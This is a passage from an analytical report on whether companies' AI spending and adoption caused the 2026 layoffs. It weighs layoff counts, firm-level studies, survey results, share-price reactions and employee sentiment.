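Atlassian doesn't need such savings just to give its own staff AI tools. If a job there costs $250,000 a year, cutting the 1,600 jobs saves $400 million a year. Giving all of the roughly 14,400 remaining employees the company's top AI allowance of $2,000 a month would cost about $350 million a year, and most of them get less or work outside research and development. The rest could go to AI features in its products and to sales, as Atlassian said. The company could have paid for these from its free cash flow, which was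 about $1.4 billion in the year to June 2025. But it also reported a small operating loss that year, which gave it a reason to want higher profit.

Block, the payments company that owns Square and Cash App, blamed AI most directly when it cut 40% of its staff. To produce as much as before, each remaining employee would have to do two-thirds more work on average. None of the company-wide studies of AI found gains close to that. Block must have expected much larger gains later, planned to drop some of its work, or employed more people than it needed. Overstaffing is plausible, because its staff had grown from under 4,000 at the end of 2019 to about 13,000 four years later. Block's gross profit rose to more than $10 billion in 2025, so the cost of AI didn't force it to cut jobs.

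All six companies could have paid for their AI spending in 2026 without these cuts, though Oracle would have had the least room. The spending didn't force the cuts, but it may still have been the reason for them, because a company can cut jobs to protect its profit even when it can afford not to.

### What counts of AI-attributed cuts show

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed employees find new work, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. A cut counts as AI-attributed if the employer names AI as a reason, whether or not AI now does the work. Challenger counted 112,713 such cuts from January to July 2026, compared with 54,836 in all of 2025, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). The total reached 142,393 by the end of November, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

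The table splits the year into shorter periods. It combines these totals with earlier totals from Angelo (2026), *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think*, and CME Group (2026), and with the total for all cuts from Blumenfeld (2026), *Challenger Report*.

| 2026 | AI-attributed cuts | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–April | 49,135 | 300,749 | 16% |
| May | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
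| June–July | 24,999 | 79,278 | 32% |
| August–October | 8,688 | 140,156 | 6% |
| November | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| Total | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

Job cuts attributed to AI come in bursts, probably because a few large companies can account for much of a month's total. They almost stopped between August and October, even though the four largest builders of AI infrastructure spent a record amount on it in the third quarter. Spending evidently doesn't lead to cuts month by month, though companies may have cut jobs in the spring to prepare for autumn spending.

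Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that consumer products makers and insurers had joined technology companies in citing AI as a reason for November's job cuts. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030. Firms like these don't build huge data centres, so they have much less need to cut jobs to pay for AI. A plan that runs to 2030 must also rely on what managers expect automation to do.

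An employer's stated reason for a job cut is better evidence of how it wants to explain the cut than of what caused it. A company may name AI because that sounds better to investors than falling sales or careless hiring. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that there is some real displacement but also "some AI washing", in which companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Other companies may avoid mentioning AI because they fear the reaction of staff and customers. The count also combines companies that cut jobs to buy servers with companies whose software has replaced their clerks, since both can name AI.

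Part of the increase could be relabelling, with employers attributing cuts to AI that they would previously have attributed to something else. AI-attributed cuts rose by 160% between the first eleven months of 2025 and the same months of 2026, while all announced cuts fell by 41%. Much of that fall came from government, which announced roughly 300,000 cuts in the 2025 period and 23,794 in the 2026 period. Excluding government, cuts for reasons other than AI fell by about 36%, assuming that government attributed none of its cuts to AI.

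But relabeling job cuts wouldn't change an industry's total. Technology companies announced 178,450 cuts through November, 16% more than a year earlier, while total cuts outside technology fell. This is some evidence that AI is causing additional cuts in the industry that spends the most on it and uses it the most. It doesn't show whether the spending or the use is responsible, and technology companies may have had other reasons to shrink.

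National labour data can't establish whether AI spending causes job cuts either. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market research firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that people were describing AI as replacing workers en masse, but "we are not seeing that in the labor data". The official figures are consistent with her view so far. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

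These data are good evidence against mass replacement, but they provide little evidence about the cuts in Challenger's count, which are too few to show up in them. The American labour force has about 170 million people, so if all 142,393 cuts had already happened and nobody affected had found new work, the unemployment rate would be less than 0.1 percentage points higher. In an ordinary month, American employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people for all reasons.

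Counts of layoffs also miss jobs that companies never create. Wei Cai, an accounting professor at Columbia Business School, and colleagues found in *Employer and Employee Responses to Generative AI* that employers affected by generative AI reduced their hiring. Meta's 6,000 cancelled vacancies are an unusually visible example, because most companies don't announce decisions not to hire.

### What happens to jobs at firms that invest in AI

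Researchers can get closer to the cause by comparing many companies. Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, and colleagues studied hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements by American listed companies over five years. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), Ma reports that as companies announced more AI investments, they also announced more job cuts caused by AI. Some began the layoffs before investing, to free up money.

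Ma thinks this is unlikely to be a coincidence and reflects a strategy in which companies cut staff as part of investing in AI. That is plausible, and the layoffs made in advance fit the funding explanation. But both kinds of announcement would also have become more common if companies had just started mentioning AI more often in all their announcements. A stronger test would check whether individual companies that increase AI spending then cut more jobs than similar companies that don't.

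Rice and Guerrini (2026) come close to this test in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, though they measure AI use rather than spending. They had an AI model read the earnings calls of 13,331 listed companies around the world from 2010 to 2025. A company counted as an adopter once it had described using or investing in AI in two consecutive quarters. They then matched 1,296 adopters with non-adopters in the same sector with similar size, margins, debt and growth.

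| Difference between adopters and matched companies | Before ChatGPT's release | After ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly employment growth | −0.3 points | **−0.7 points** |
| Yearly revenue growth | **−1.8 points** | +0.7 points |
| Yearly growth in revenue per employee | **−1.4 points** | +1.6 points |

Only the figures in bold are statistically significant at the 5% level. Before ChatGPT, adopters' revenue growth slowed, but they did not clearly slow their hiring. Afterwards, their employment grew more slowly and the revenue slowdown disappeared. This fits the idea that AI is starting to do some of the work.

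Matching can't account for plans that outsiders don't know about. Rice and Guerrini acknowledge that a company that has already decided to cut costs may talk about AI on its earnings calls to make the plan sound better. The cuts would then look like an effect of AI, even though the company would have made them anyway.

The results by company size are weak evidence of funding pressure. Over the whole period, medium-sized adopters had employment growth 1.9 points lower than their matches, and their debt-to-assets ratio rose by 2.9 points. The largest adopters showed no clear change in either. A company struggling to pay for AI might well borrow more and hire less, but the medium-sized adopters' revenue also grew more slowly, and weak sales could explain both the higher debt and the slower employment growth.

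Other evidence suggests that AI use does not lead to job cuts, at least in the short run. Hale (2026) reports in *New report claims companies which embrace AI also add more workers (eventually)* that companies that use AI intensively increased their employment by about 10% in the first two years. Aldasoro and colleagues also found no short-run job losses from AI at European firms.

Companies that adopt AI can increase their staff by 10% even if AI slows their employment growth, because growing companies are more likely to adopt it. Rice and Guerrini found that adopters were larger and growing faster than other companies before they adopted AI. For example, a company with 1,000 employees might grow by 5% a year with AI when it would have grown by 5.7% without it. After two years, it would have about 10% more staff than when it started, but 1,103 employees instead of the 1,117 it would have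 had without AI.

Job losses may also appear earlier than job gains. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which, when AI improves, companies soon need fewer paid hours for the products they already sell. AI also makes it easier to start new products, but these build up gradually, so the jobs they create come later. How many of the lost jobs are replaced depends on the model's assumptions. The new jobs may also be at other companies, so even an accurate count of layoffs at companies that adopt AI wouldn't measure AI's effect on total employment.

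### Whether the cuts raise returns

In a Gartner survey that Angelo describes, companies with high returns from AI had cut jobs at nearly the same rate as those with low returns or worse results, although job cuts should make the return look better by turning saved hours into lower wage costs. Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Of the companies that had piloted AI or autonomous technology, 80% reported workforce reductions. Those with the highest gains used AI to make employees more productive, which Gartner calls "people amplification".

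The survey doesn't prove that job cuts are useless. Companies with high and low returns could have cut jobs at similar rates for opposite reasons, some because AI worked well and others to make up for money they had lost on it. But if most cuts had followed real time savings, companies with high returns should have cut more. The result therefore favours explanations in which companies need money, expect savings that have not arrived, or have other reasons to cut.

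Job cuts can also cost more than the business case assumes. Suppose a firm dismisses 100 people who each cost $150,000 a year, expecting to save $15 million a year. It pays them $5 million in severance. If the AI tool then does only part of their work and the firm has to hire 40 contractors at $200,000 each, it spends another $8 million and saves only $2 million in the first year.

Investors don't seem to reward the cuts much either. Ma and colleagues found that the average share price reaction to AI-linked layoff announcements was close to zero. Block's shares jumped, but more than half of the reactions were negative or close to zero.

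If investors believed that job cuts would save money, share prices should often rise sharply when companies announce them. For example, a company worth $100 billion, or 25 times its yearly free cash flow, might announce cuts that permanently save $200 million a year after tax. At the same multiple, the saving is worth $5 billion, so the shares should rise by 5%. If they don't, investors may have already expected the cuts, may see them as a sign of weak business, or may think the company will lose as much in output as it saves in wages. In any of these cases, managers who cut jobs to raise the share price will often be disappointed.

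The longer-run evidence is weaker. According to Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026), CNBC tracked 23 companies that had linked layoffs to AI and found that by mid-May, 13 were trading below their share price on the day of the announcement. If each stock had been equally likely to rise or fall, 13 or more would have fallen about a third of the time. The count also doesn't compare the stocks with the rest of the market, so it shows little about the effect of the layoffs.

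Ma thinks layoffs can reduce the return on AI by turning employees against it. His team, whose AI Sentiment Tracker covers more than 3,200 firms, analysed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor. He said in the Miami Herald's *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions* that comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews as a whole, and that job security was the biggest worry. Firms whose employees felt worse about AI also had lower productivity, while managers' optimism about AI had no measurable connection with productivity.

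Employees' attitudes toward AI seem to be getting worse. Glassdoor found that the positive share of AI-related reviews fell from 81% in 2019 to 43% in 2026, according to Human Resources Director's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative*. Part of the fall may come from a change in who writes about AI, since few people outside technical jobs had much reason to mention it in 2019. Cai and colleagues also found that the affected employees were more concerned about job security and gave their chief executives worse ratings.

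Ma's argument is plausible because an employee who finds a way to do a task in half the time has little reason to tell a manager who might then cut the job. The firm gets less from AI because it can't spread a method it doesn't know about. But the causation could also run the other way, because employees at a struggling firm have more reason to fear for their jobs and to write angry reviews. To separate the two explanations, researchers could track employee sentiment and productivity before and after AI-linked layoffs, and compare them with those at firms that had similar results beforehand but kept their staff.
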